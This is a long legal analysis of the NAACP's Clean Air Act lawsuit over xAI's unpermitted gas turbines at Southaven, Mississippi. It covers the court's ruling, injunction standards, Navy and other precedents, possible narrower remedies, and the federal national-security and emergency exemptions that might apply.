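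The most useful air modeling comes from xAI's side. When MZX Tech applied for its permanent plant, its consultants modeled how the exhaust would spread. The plant would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, less than a quarter of what the original 27 turbines could emit, but the model still projected pollution above "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away.

Those levels are screening values. A plant that exceeds them must study its effects more fully, but it has not necessarily made the air unlawful or unsafe, and Mississippi did grant the permit. Multiplying the result by four would not give the effect of the temporary turbines, because the height and heat of the exhaust also affect where it goes. Still, the model makes it hard for xAI to say that a larger amount of pollution from the same address stays on its own land.

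For its health claims, the NAACP relies on an expert's review of existing research. Nitrogen dioxide irritates the airways, and fine particles raise the risk of heart and lung disease. Even short-term increases in exposure are associated with more hospital admissions for stroke and heart failure. A federal court in Missouri concluded in 2019 that fine particles have no known safe level. This is good evidence that extra pollution raises risk across a population, but it doesn't show who in Southaven will fall ill, or how many people will.

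Local air was already poor. The American Lung Association gave both DeSoto and Shelby counties an "F" for ozone in 2026. Its grades draw on monitoring from earlier years, so they don't show how much pollution the turbines added. Thermal drone footage on Earthjustice's website shows unpermitted turbines running in early 2026, but it cannot measure their emissions.

The NAACP's members mostly describe fear and changed habits. One man with sinus trouble now keeps his garage door shut. A registered nurse who lived less than a mile from the plant moved to get away from it. Courts accept reasonable fears of this kind as an injury that lets a person sue. The permit claims do not require proof that the exhaust made a particular neighbor ill, which would be much harder to get.

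### What did the October 30 ruling settle?

Bot Mutiny quotes Judge Brown as writing that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP" (state implementation plan). According to Stan, she relied on the federal rules that the state plan adopts. xAI can appeal, but it will struggle to reopen the point before her with new evidence, because the federal definition depends on facts it can hardly deny, such as that the turbines burn a lot of gas and don't move under their own power.

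She also dealt with xAI's argument that it had relied on the state's view. According to Stan, she found that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but that the position did not bind the court. This weakens the position of any company that relies on a favorable letter from a state agency instead of getting a permit.

The letter could still reduce any fine xAI faces. Owners are generally liable under the Act even if they didn't mean to violate it, but judges must consider good-faith efforts to comply when they set a fine. xAI can say that it asked and got a written answer. The NAACP can reply that judges must also consider what a company gained by not complying, which for xAI was months of electricity.

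The judge did not find that xAI had violated the Clean Air Act. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The NAACP must still prove what the plant could emit, when the defendants built and ran it, and that it harms at least one member. It must also prove that xAI failed to meet the formaldehyde limit or to test and report. Much of the proof about the permits is already in xAI's own letters and applications, and the company's main excuse for not having permits has failed.

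## Could national security keep the turbines running even if they break the law?

It could, at least for some months. A federal judge who finds that a company is probably breaking a pollution law can still let the plant run. Before ordering it to close, she must weigh the harm to each side and the public interest, including any threat to the armed forces. Judge Brown set the Pentagon's evidence aside when she ruled on dismissal because it had no bearing on who controls the suit, but it is relevant to whether to stop the turbines.

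The NAACP's motion of May 6 asks the judge to bar xAI and MZX Tech from running any unpermitted turbine until it has a permit and pollution controls. The court scheduled a hearing for August 24 and then postponed it, Benzinga reported. On October 12, xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the hearing was "looming" and that the judge intended to proceed that month, according to Bot Mutiny. About a week later, the Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case, but press reports on the October rulings do not mention a hearing on the motion. Earthjustice's list of developments, which runs to October 30, shows no decision on the motion, which by then had been pending for almost six months.

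The wait has helped xAI, because the turbines have kept running. An order would now help the neighbors less and burden xAI less, since all the temporary turbines are due to be removed by July 2027.

### What does the NAACP have to prove?

A judge grants a preliminary injunction before trial, on incomplete evidence, so courts treat it as an exceptional remedy. Under the test that the Supreme Court stated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the NAACP must show that:

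1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money paid later could not put right;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favors it;
4. the order would be in the public interest.

The NAACP is strongest on the first point. In May, it cited a 1980 Fifth Circuit decision to argue that "some likelihood of success" is enough when the other factors are strong. On October 30, Judge Brown rejected xAI's main justification for having no permits, so the NAACP hardly needs that argument now.

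Irreparable harm is harder to prove. The NAACP relies on members such as Stephanie Norvell, who lives less than a mile from the plant. She and her husband have survived cancer and have heart conditions, and she worries about breathing the exhaust while she gardens or sits on her deck. Robert Tipton, who leads the NAACP's DeSoto County chapter, lives about five miles away. He fears that the pollution will aggravate his sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

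xAI answers that the Southaven and Memphis area officially meets the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It says monitoring data and expert modeling show that the turbines have not caused a breach of those standards and will not cause one. That could be true and the NAACP could still be right, because extra fine particles raise the risk of illness even in air that meets the standard. But a reasonable fear of pollution, which is enough to let a person sue, may not be enough to show that harm is *likely*.

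The NAACP also accurately quotes *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), where the Supreme Court wrote that money can seldom remedy environmental injury. But the Court refused the injunction that Alaska Native villages wanted against oil exploration, because it thought the exploration was unlikely to damage the fish and game the villagers lived on. It also told lower courts not to presume irreparable harm merely because someone had skipped a required environmental procedure. The NAACP therefore needs its health evidence to show irreparable harm, and can't rely on the missing permits alone.

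xAI can also argue that the NAACP waited too long. Eighteen turbines were powering the data center by November 2025, but the NAACP did not ask for an emergency order until May 2026. Judges sometimes treat such a delay as a sign that the harm is bearable. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the claim about Mississippi's basic construction permit required 60 days' notice.

xAI argues that the balance of hardship favors it because a sudden loss of power would cost it billions of dollars and cut off hundreds of millions of users. The NAACP replies that pollution controls are a cost of doing business and that xAI chose to build first. It also argues that Congress already settled that balance by forbidding the conduct, and quotes a 1992 Eighth Circuit decision in support.

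The argument about Congress has weakened since 1992. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to apply the ordinary four-part test unless Congress has clearly replaced it. The Clean Air Act gives judges power to enforce its rules in a citizen suit but does not require them to stop every violation immediately.

The security argument bears most directly on the public interest. The NAACP cites a 1986 Fifth Circuit statement that enforcing environmental laws is in the public interest. On the other side are the Stanley declaration and a letter from Governor Reeves. According to Route Fifty, Reeves wrote that xAI's investment will create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers, and he too called a shutdown a national security risk. His economic point is loosely connected to the motion, because a company that has put $20 billion into Mississippi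 is unlikely to leave over some months of reduced power. Stanley's point is more serious. The analyst Emily Tucker thinks the security argument could limit the remedies a court orders, even if it can't defeat the suit.

A party that wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. A bond matching xAI's claimed losses would run to billions of dollars and end the NAACP's request. The NAACP has asked for no bond or a nominal one, and Fifth Circuit precedent allows a judge to require none.

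### When did the Navy avoid an injunction?

The closest precedent for letting an unpermitted polluter keep operating is *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). The Navy trained pilots and ships' crews at Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico, and some of their bombs and shells landed in the sea. Puerto Rico's governor, Carlos Romero Barceló, and others sued under several environmental laws. The trial judge held that these munitions were a pollutant under the Clean Water Act, so the Navy needed a permit, which it did not have.

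The judge ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue in the meantime, because he had found no appreciable harm to the water and thought a halt would gravely injure the Navy and the country. The First Circuit overruled him, reasoning that Congress had banned discharges without a permit and left judges no choice but to stop them.

The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, 8–1. Justice Byron White wrote that a judge is "not mechanically obligated to grant an injunction for every violation of law". He reasoned that the Clean Water Act was meant to achieve clean water, and the permit was a means to that end. A judge could pursue that aim with fines or an order to apply for a permit.

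xAI could use almost every step of this. The Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision closely resembles the one in the Clean Water Act. Southaven, too, has a missing permit, a security interest and a plan to comply later. But the trial judge in Puerto Rico had heard the evidence and found the water unharmed. If Judge Brown finds that the exhaust is probably hurting people, a large part of the reasoning in *Romero-Barcelo* falls away. White also put a limit on the judge's patience. If it became clear that no permit was coming and that the Navy would not comply, she would have to strike the balance again.

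Security played a larger part in *Winter*, the case that supplies the four-part test. The Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California using a type of sonar that locates quiet submarines. Environmental groups said the sound could injure whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first. A district judge let the exercises go ahead under six restrictions. The Navy challenged only two, which required ships to turn off the sonar when anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards and to reduce its power in certain sea conditions.

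The Supreme Court struck down both. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the lower courts had applied the wrong legal standard by asking only whether irreparable harm was *possible*. Even if harm to the whales was likely, he wrote, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed it. Senior officers had explained that need in sworn declarations, and Roberts wrote that courts should give great deference to the military's judgment about how important a military interest is. He did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

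The government would like Judge Brown to treat Stanley as the Supreme Court treated those officers. There is a difference in what they swore to. The officers described what each restriction would do to an exercise that they ran themselves, and some of it was checkable. The Navy's previous shutdown zone had a radius of 200 yards, so the new one was eleven times as wide and covered

11² = 121

times the area. Roberts used this comparison to explain why training would suffer. Stanley gives no comparable figure linking a loss of megawatts at Southaven to a loss of anything at the Pentagon.

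*Winter* is also less one-sided than its result suggests. The Navy had stopped contesting four of the six restrictions, including a ban on sonar within 12 nautical miles of the coast, so those four survived. Roberts added that military interests "do not always trump other considerations".

### When did a court stop a project whatever the cost?

Opponents of the Navy cited *TVA v. Hill* (1978) as a case that goes the other way. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that also generates Memphis's grid power, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when biologists discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the river behind it. Closing the dam would have destroyed the fish's only habitat known at the time. The government had spent more than $100 million, and Congress kept funding the work even after it learned of the threat to the fish.

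The Supreme Court stopped the dam anyway, 6–3. The Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to make sure their projects did not jeopardize a listed species. Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that Congress had given endangered species priority over nearly everything else, and that judges had no authority to reweigh that priority. Congress exempted the dam the next year.

In *Romero-Barcelo*, White explained why the two cases had different outcomes. Only an order to halt could have kept the agency in Tennessee within the law, because the fish's extinction would have been permanent. The Navy in Puerto Rico could still get a permit and comply after breaking the law for a time.

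Air pollution fits the second pattern better. xAI can install controls or replace the turbines, and the air will then be cleaner. But people who breathe the exhaust in the meantime may have strokes or die early, and those harms are as irreversible as an extinction. The NAACP did not discuss either case in its May brief. It would probably do better to accept that Judge Brown has discretion and argue that the health evidence should govern how she uses it.

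#### What have courts done about plants without permits?

The NAACP cites no Fifth Circuit decision that ordered a running power plant to close for lack of an air permit. In the 1986 decision it quotes on the public interest, a bankrupt refinery company wanted relief from hazardous waste rules. The ExxonMobil case ended in a penalty, and the Baytown complex stayed open.

Two decisions from other circuits are more useful. In *Sierra Club v. Franklin County Power* (2008), the Seventh Circuit upheld an order forbidding a company to build a coal plant in Illinois until it had a valid PSD permit, the same kind of permit xAI lacks. The court upheld the order despite the company's investment. However, the plant had not been built, so nobody lost any electricity.

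The other is the federal case against Ameren Missouri, which had rebuilt parts of its Rush Island coal plant without PSD permits. The NAACP quotes the trial judge's 2019 finding that pollution controls are a cost of doing business, but leaves out that he gave Ameren about four and a half years to comply. When the company chose to retire the plant instead, he let it run on a limited basis until October 2024 because the regional grid still needed it. The plant had served the public for decades, though, while xAI's turbines serve one customer. The case shows that a judge can find a serious permit violation, reject the company's excuses and still delay the shutdown to protect people who depend on the power.

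### Does it matter that xAI is a private company?

In both Navy cases, the military was the polluter. An injunction would have restricted how officers trained, and the courts deferred to those officers' judgment about the consequences. In Southaven, the Pentagon is a customer that neither owns the turbines nor runs the data center. xAI decides how to divide the electricity among the military, the public and the rival AI companies that use its buildings.

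Judge Brown has good reason to accept Stanley's judgment that Grok is valuable to the armed forces. She has much less reason to defer to him on whether xAI could serve the military with half as much power, because that question is about a private company's operations. xAI can answer it with records, and the NAACP's lawyers can cross-examine the witness who presents them.

A private supplier also has a commercial reason to present its own losses as the country's. Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's director of enforcement, calls the national security claim "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies" in the group's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s xAI*. That goes too far as an account of the Pentagon's motives, since the department may want Grok for its own reasons, but xAI's commercial interest is a fair reason to test what the company says.

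A patent dispute over the BlackBerry is a closer comparison than the cases about whales or bombs. NTP, a patent-holding company, won a verdict against the device's maker, Research In Motion, and asked for an order that would have shut down BlackBerry service in the US. The Justice Department told the court that federal employees relied on the devices. NTP then offered to exempt government users, but the department worried that nobody could reliably separate them from everyone else. The companies settled for $612.5 million in 2006, before the judge decided whether to issue the order.

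An exemption of that kind might be easier in Memphis. By the earlier estimate, a single turbine could supply ten times the military's heaviest reported use of Grok. Stanley's main concern is training new versions of Grok, which takes far more power. But xAI could tell the judge how much power training needs, and she could let enough turbines run to supply it.

### What about the turbines xAI added after the warning?

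xAI had 27 turbines at the plant when the NAACP sent its notice in February. The six it had added by mid-April were among the largest on site and would have counted as a major pollution source by themselves, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. xAI kept adding turbines during the lawsuit, and by October the number in dispute was 69, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*.

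That is 42 more than when the warning arrived, and judges give little weight to hardship that a party brings on itself. In *Davis v. Mineta* (2002), the Tenth Circuit halted a Utah highway project even though the state had already signed contracts for it. The court said the officials had "jumped the gun" and were largely responsible for their own harm. In the Navy cases, by contrast, the training had gone on for decades before anyone sued.

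xAI can reasonably cite the state's letter to defend its use of the first 27 turbines. It can also say the state still agrees with it. Mississippi's regulator maintains that the turbines comply with its rules, and it let some of them run for five months beyond the original twelve months because the permanent plant was late. The letter is a weaker defense for the later turbines, because by then xAI had been told in a detailed legal notice that the state was wrong. xAI chose to make Colossus 2 depend on more unpermitted power while a court was considering whether to take that power away.

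If shutting down the turbines would harm the military, it would do so whether or not xAI had behaved well, and the military did not install them. A judge could reasonably count xAI's conduct against it when weighing xAI's losses, but not when weighing harm to the military. Taken too far, though, this approach would reward suppliers for making themselves hard to shut down.

### What could the judge order instead of a shutdown?

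Judge Brown can order something narrower than what the NAACP has asked for. The figures below are only estimates of how much turbine power each option would remove. They assume a total capacity of 1,000 megawatts, about half from the first 27 turbines and half from those added by mid-May, though xAI has since added some turbines and removed others. The percentages are shares of the turbines' capacity. If Colossus 2 also draws power from the grid, each would be a smaller share of its total supply.

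| Order | Turbine capacity lost | Effect on pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every temporary turbine | 100% | Ends it |
| Stop the turbines added after the February notice | About 50% | Cuts potential nitrogen oxides by about two-thirds |
| Run only the turbines known to have controls | About 75% or more | Removes the dirtiest machines |
| Add controls, five turbines at a time | About 9% while the work lasts | Up to 90% less nitrogen oxide from each treated turbine |
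| Rest half the fleet on 30 smoggy days a year | 50% on those days, 4% over the year | Helps when ozone is worst |
| Set a deadline for replacing the turbines | None until the deadline | None until the deadline |
| Impose penalties alone | None | None directly |

The third row depends on the NAACP's statement that the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines had suitable controls. At no more than the original plant's average of about 18 megawatts each, they can supply

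14 × 18.3 ≈ 256 megawatts,

or about a quarter of the assumed fleet. If some of the turbines added later also have controls, the loss would be smaller.

Requiring controls on the rest of the turbines seems to best address both sides' stated concerns. The neighbors would get most of the benefit of a shutdown, and Colossus 2 would keep most of its power. xAI's Colossus 1 permit already requires the same technology. The obstacle is time, because if ordering and fitting the equipment took six months, xAI would finish shortly before it had to remove the turbines.

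A limit on hours would be quicker, but it couldn't bring the plant under the PSD threshold without nearly closing it. The equivalent of 53 days a year at full power, which would keep the first 27 turbines below it, is an average of

495 × 53 ÷ 365 ≈ 72 megawatts.

A limit aimed at the days with the worst ozone makes more sense. The NAACP stresses that ozone forms faster in summer, and a company can pause training a model more easily than it can switch off a chatbot. But an order issued in winter would do little until the following summer, when the last temporary turbines are due to be removed.

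A deadline would disrupt xAI least. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says an enforceable state order already sets a retirement date for each turbine. Judge Brown could turn those dates into a federal order, so that xAI would face contempt of court if it missed one. That would help the neighbors, because the state has already extended one deadline. She could also tie the removals to the startup of the new plant's turbines. Those 41 turbines will generate 1,200 megawatts, or about 29 megawatts each, so the first 17 could replace all 27 original temporary turbines. Grid power would help less, since an upgrade like the one at Colossus 1 would replace only about 15 percent of the assumed fleet.

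Penalties would come only at the end of the case, and xAI could treat them as part of its electricity bill. At the maximum rate, with each of the NAACP's three claims counted as one violation, the fine would be $373,278 a day. If the original 27 turbines ran at full power, they would generate 11,880 megawatt-hours a day, so the fine would come to

$373,278 ÷ 11,880 ≈ $31 per megawatt-hour,

or about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spread over the larger fleet it would be about half that. A company that says a loss of power would cost it billions would gladly pay this much to keep the turbines on. The NAACP warned Judge Brown about exactly that, arguing that to let the plant run during the case would reward companies that build without permits in the hope that they can "pay a penalty" later.

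## What national security exemptions does pollution law already contain?

Congress has written several exemptions for national security and emergencies into pollution law, each with its own conditions. Based on the known facts about Southaven, none of the Clean Air Act's exemptions would excuse the missing permits. An emergency order under the Federal Power Act comes closer, because it can protect a power plant from a citizen suit while the plant follows the order.

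| Provision | Who decides | Longest period | Private plant? | Missing PSD permit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act § 118(b): federal facilities | President | 1 year, renewable | No | Yes, for a federal source |
| Clean Air Act § 112(i)(4): toxic pollutants | President | 2 years, renewable | Yes | No |
| Clean Air Act § 110(f): energy emergencies | President, then governor | 4 months | Yes | Probably, but only to protect jobs or household energy |
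| Federal Power Act § 202(c): emergency generation | Energy Secretary | 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with pollution rules | Yes, though untested for a plant like xAI's | Only while the plant runs under the order |

### Could the President treat the turbines as a federal facility?

Federal agencies must obey air pollution rules, including permit rules, just as private companies must. Section 118(b) lets the President exempt "any emission source of any department, agency, or instrumentality in the executive branch" if he determines that doing so is "in the paramount interest of the United States", according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7418*. Each exemption lasts at most a year, though he can grant another by making a new determination. Every January he must give Congress his reasons.

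Stanley called Grok's operation "a matter of paramount national security", which is close to this wording. But the Pentagon is only a customer of the company that runs the turbines. If buying a company's product made its smokestack a source "of" the Pentagon, the exemption would cover every steel mill that sells to a naval shipyard.

The Pentagon could perhaps bring the turbines within section 118(b) by taking them over. The President could then waive the permits, but not the national emission standards for new gas turbines, because those fall under section 111 and Congress forbade any exemption from that section under section 118(b). The President can also write longer-lasting rules for military property that is "uniquely military in nature", but a gas turbine that powers a public chatbot hardly fits that description.

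Presidents have used "paramount interest" exemptions for the government's own activities. In 1980 Jimmy Carter exempted Fort Allen, a military base in Puerto Rico, from several pollution laws to house Cuban and Haitian refugees there. In 2008 George W. Bush exempted the Navy's sonar exercises from a coastal protection law during the litigation that became *Winter*. The case continued because the Navy's opponents also had a claim under another law.

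### Could he waive the formaldehyde rules?

Section 112(i)(4) covers private plants. It lets the President exempt "any stationary source" from "any standard or limitation" on toxic pollutants, according to the text that McLamb (2025), an EPA employee, emailed to colleagues in March 2025. The President must determine that the technology to meet the standard "is not available" and that an exemption is "in the national security interests of the United States". An exemption lasts up to two years, and the President can extend it more than once.

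To use the exemption, xAI would have to accept that its turbines are stationary, after arguing that they are mobile. That concession would hurt the company less now that Judge Brown has rejected the argument. But the exemption would help only with the formaldehyde claim, because the permit requirements come from other parts of the Act. Tom's Hardware reported allegations that the enlarged plant could release more than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides for every ton of formaldehyde.

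The technology condition would also be hard to meet honestly. Operators already fit gas turbines with oxidation catalysts, which help turn formaldehyde into carbon dioxide and water. The NAACP accuses xAI of exceeding the limit and also of failing to test and report, which is a matter of measurement and paperwork.

The PSD program has its own small role for the President. If a governor and a federal land manager disagree about a permit that would affect a protected area such as a national park, the President can resolve the dispute, and courts may not review his finding. This power helps decide what a permit may allow, but it doesn't let a company build without one.

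### How has President Trump used the toxic-pollutant exemption?

According to *A Free Pass to Polluters*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), no President used section 112(i)(4) in its first 55 years, and Trump used it seven times in 2025. NRDC is an environmental group that is challenging the exemptions in court.

Companies covered by any of the nine recent rules listed in EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* had until March 31, 2025, to explain by email why they qualified for an exemption. In *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, Olalde (2026) drew on 3,000 pages of those emails and found that the White House had approved more than 180 requests, for facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico. About 250,000 people live within a mile of those facilities.

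Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), an article by an NRDC lawyer who is working on the lawsuits, lists the industries:

- In April 2025 the President exempted 68 coal-fired power plants, and three more in July. Together they are about a third of the industry.
- In July 2025 he exempted 50 chemical manufacturers, nearly 45 percent of commercial sterilizers, and every plant that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore.
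- In October 2025 he exempted one of the country's two operating copper smelters.
- In November 2025 he exempted all coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for making steel.

President Trump exempted more chemical plants in July 2026, bringing the total to 70. The rule he exempted them from covers more than 200 plants, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026), so about a third are now exempt.

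There is some basis for connecting these industries with security, since a country at war needs steel, copper, electricity and sterile medical equipment. The finding that the technology is unavailable is much harder to defend. Just Security reports that some of the exempted coal plants and sterilizers had already submitted data showing they could meet the new limits. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke ovens would not face "significant immediate compliance challenges", but six weeks later the President determined that the technology they needed was not available.

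The companies' best answer is that cost should affect whether technology counts as "available". FMMI, the Freeport-McMoRan subsidiary that runs the exempted smelter in Arizona, argued in its request that technology is not available if it is "radically cost-ineffective". It also said that, to its knowledge, no court had meaningfully interpreted "available" in this section of the statute. The cost argument is reasonable for equipment that would bankrupt a plant or that exists only in a laboratory. It doesn't help a plant that already meets the standard, and it would be of little help to xAI, which has spent billions of dollars on its data centers.

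The 2025 exemptions also gave existing plants more time to meet updated rules, whereas xAI would be asking for relief from a formaldehyde limit that was already in force when it brought in the turbines.

#### Where do the lawsuits stand?

Environmental and community groups have brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The one over coal plants is probably the furthest from a decision on the merits. In September 2025, Judge Paul Friedman paused it until March 2026 because the EPA was reconsidering the rules and might make the dispute moot, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The other four concern chemical plants, coke ovens, taconite plants and sterilizers. In March 2026, another judge combined those four to decide their shared legal questions, and in April the court reassigned them to Friedman. In August,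 the NRDC lawyer described all five suits as ongoing and mentioned no ruling on whether the exemptions were lawful.

The groups argue that the President acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the power that Congress gave him. The U.S. Department of Justice responds in its *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that Congress specified in detail who may sue under the Clean Air Act and over what, and did not include presidential exemptions. It also argues that courts cannot give the President orders about his official decisions, and that there is nothing to order the EPA to do because the exemptions take effect without the agency. If a court can review the exemptions at all, the department says, it may ask only whether the President *made* the required determination. On that view, an exemption would protect a plant even if the determination about the technology were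 false.

Just Security replies that this would make Congress's conditions meaningless. It quotes *Trump v. Cook*, a recent Supreme Court decision about removing officials for cause, to argue that reserving a decision for the President does not let him make it for "any reason, or no reason". This reading of the conditions seems right, but the department has a good procedural case. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared claims of this kind to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

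The procedure would be easier in Southaven. If the President exempted the turbines, xAI would presumably raise it as a defense in the NAACP's existing suit. Judge Brown could then decide whether the exemption was valid without ordering the President to do anything, although the department would still argue that she could not question his findings.

The department's argument in Washington also fits badly with its argument in Mississippi. In Washington, it treats the Act's rules about lawsuits as complete, so that judges may not add to them, but in Mississippi it asked Judge Brown to find that the same Act lets it dismiss citizen suits, though Congress never mentioned such a right. The department can point out that judges have a special reason for caution when they review the President's actions, because the Supreme Court has said that a law's silence is not enough to allow such review. But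 the NAACP isn't asking a court to review anything the President did.

### Could Mississippi suspend its own rules?

Section 110(f) covers private plants and can suspend "any part" of a state implementation plan, which in Mississippi includes the permit rules at issue. The procedure, set out in the official text published by govinfo, has several steps:

1. The owner of a fuel-burning stationary source applies to the governor.
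2. After public notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the governor petitions the President.
3. The President personally determines that there is a national or regional energy emergency so severe that a suspension may be necessary and other responses may be inadequate.
4. The governor finds that a temporary emergency near the plant involves "high levels of unemployment or loss of necessary energy supplies for residential dwellings", and that a suspension would at least partly relieve it.

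The suspension lasts no more than four months, and the EPA can disapprove it if the governor's findings do not meet the conditions. A plant cannot get a second suspension for the same emergency.

Governor Reeves supports xAI and would probably be willing to petition. He would have trouble making the last finding, because the turbines supply a data center rather than homes, and a promise of future jobs from xAI is not evidence of high unemployment now. Military need is not on the list. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, but under another law and without a governor's petition, so the declaration doesn't meet these conditions. Even a valid suspension would cover less than half of the nine months from late October 2026 until the last temporary turbines are due to leave.

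Section 110(g) gives governors one other emergency power. If the EPA has not acted for a year on a state's proposal to revise its plan, the governor can suspend the rule the state wants to revise to prevent a plant from closing for "one year or more" and causing substantial unemployment. The temporary turbines will not stay in Southaven for another year, so this power doesn't apply to them either.

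### Could the Energy Secretary order the turbines to run?

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to generate electricity in an emergency, such as a shortage of power or a sudden rise in demand. The Secretary can act without a hearing or advance notice. Until 2015, obeying an order could put a company in violation of pollution law. In 2005 the Energy Department ordered the power company Mirant to keep a coal plant near Washington, D.C. available, and Virginia's regulator later fined Mirant for pollution it released while complying.

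In 2015, Congress provided that if a company has to break an environmental rule to comply with an emergency order, its conduct does not count as a violation and cannot lead to a fine or a citizen suit. An order that might conflict with environmental law must require generation only during the hours needed to meet the emergency. As far as practicable, it must also follow environmental law and limit environmental harm. It expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but must consult the relevant environmental agency and include the conditions that the agency considers necessary, as far as practicable.

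The Trump administration has used these orders to keep old power plants open. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay available, and then repeatedly renewed the order. Such renewals make the 90-day limit a weaker restraint on a determined administration than it seems.

An order for Southaven could protect xAI while it ran the turbines as directed. It would not excuse the company for building the plant without permits in 2025, or for the months the plant has already run. It would be harder still to find an emergency that justifies the order. If Colossus 2 loses its turbines, xAI's computers go down but nobody else loses electricity, unless the local grid tries to supply the data center and cannot meet the demand. The utility can avoid that by refusing to supply the extra power.

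The government might have a stronger argument under the section's opening words, which say that the section also applies "[d]uring the continuance of any war in which the United States is engaged". xAI has told the Fifth Circuit that the military relies on Grok in "an ongoing military conflict". It is unclear whether a conflict counts as a war under the section if Congress has not declared one, and the Secretary would still have to judge that the order served the public interest. The Energy Department would also be using a law about electricity supply for a new purpose, protecting the supply of computing. Still, this is the existing power the government could most plausibly try to use.

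### What happened in the Area 51 cases?

In the best-known environmental dispute over a secret military site, an exemption worked alongside the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security.

In 1994, former workers and the widows of two others filed two lawsuits over an Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly known as Area 51. They said crews there had burned hazardous waste in open pits and the smoke had made workers ill. One suit accused the military of violating the federal hazardous waste law, which holds federal facilities to requirements "both substantive and procedural" (OpenJurist, *42 USC 6961*). The other accused the EPA of failing to inspect the site.

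The EPA inspected the Air Force site after the litigation began. The trial judge held that the agency had to make the results public unless the President exempted the site. President Bill Clinton did so in September 1995, finding that an exemption was in the paramount interest of the United States. He excused the site only from rules that would have required it to disclose classified information to unauthorized people. The Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully, and Clinton and his successors had to renew the exemption each year.

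The state secrets privilege, rather than the exemption, therefore defeated the claim about burning waste. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall formally claimed the privilege, and the trial judge dismissed the case against the military. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). The judges had examined classified statements in private and concluded that the case could not proceed without risking disclosure of secrets. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had replaced the privilege when it gave the President power to exempt facilities. The court disagreed because an exemption excuses a facility from a rule, while the privilege protects information in a lawsuit. No court decided whether the Air Force had burned the waste illegally.

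The government could not easily repeat this in Southaven, because the main evidence about the turbines is aerial photographs, permit applications and letters to a state agency, none of which is a military secret. The privilege might matter more at a hearing on whether to shut the turbines down, if the NAACP asked where the Pentagon's version of Grok runs. The head of a department would have to claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, so a declaration from Stanley would not be enough. A successful claim would keep the information out of the hearing altogether, so the judge would have less reason to believe that the military needs these particular turbines.

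### Has xAI or another data center received an exemption?

There is no public sign that xAI has asked for any of these exemptions or received one. Companies had to email the EPA to request one by March 31, 2025, four months before the first turbines reached Southaven, and none of the nine rules on the agency's list covers gas turbines. An exemption was not among the reasons the Justice Department gave for dismissing the NAACP's suit in June 2026, or among the grounds on which Judge Brown rejected xAI's own motion, as Bot Mutiny quotes them. xAI would almost certainly have mentioned an exemption if it had one.

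The industries on NRDC's list do not include data centers either, though some data centers may draw power from the exempted coal plants. The closest example of direct relief came during a winter storm in January 2026, when the Energy Department used section 202(c) to let the Texas grid operator call on data centers' backup generators, freeing up electricity for everyone else. In Southaven, xAI wants to run its generators to power its own computers, and for much longer than a storm lasts.

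### What do the exemptions imply about Southaven?

The NAACP can argue that Congress ruled out a general exemption by writing several narrow ones. Its best evidence is Section 110(i), which bars states and the EPA from modifying a plan's requirements for any stationary source by "order, suspension, plan revision, or other action", apart from listed exceptions. These include emergency suspensions and exemptions for federal facilities, but there is no exception for a private company whose product the military uses. By contrast, under a 1978 amendment to the Endangered Species Act, a committee must exempt a federal project if the Defense Secretary finds this necessary for national security. Congress evidently knew how to make the Defense Secretary's finding decisive, but did not do so for private sources of air pollution.

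Section 110(i) has a gap because it restricts states and the EPA but does not mention the President or the courts. Ending a lawsuit does not change the permit rules, as the Justice Department could point out, but if neither the government nor the neighbors can enforce a rule against xAI, the company has much the same freedom as if it were exempt.

The government can read the same provisions as proof that Congress accepted that security and emergencies sometimes justify more pollution, and trusted the President to decide when. The Supreme Court's decision about the Navy at Vieques, *Romero-Barcelo*, gives this reading some support. The President could have exempted the Navy from the Clean Water Act but had not. The lower court took the power to exempt as a sign that judges should not excuse the Navy themselves. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the exemption served a "different and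 complementary purpose" and did not remove judges' discretion over remedies.

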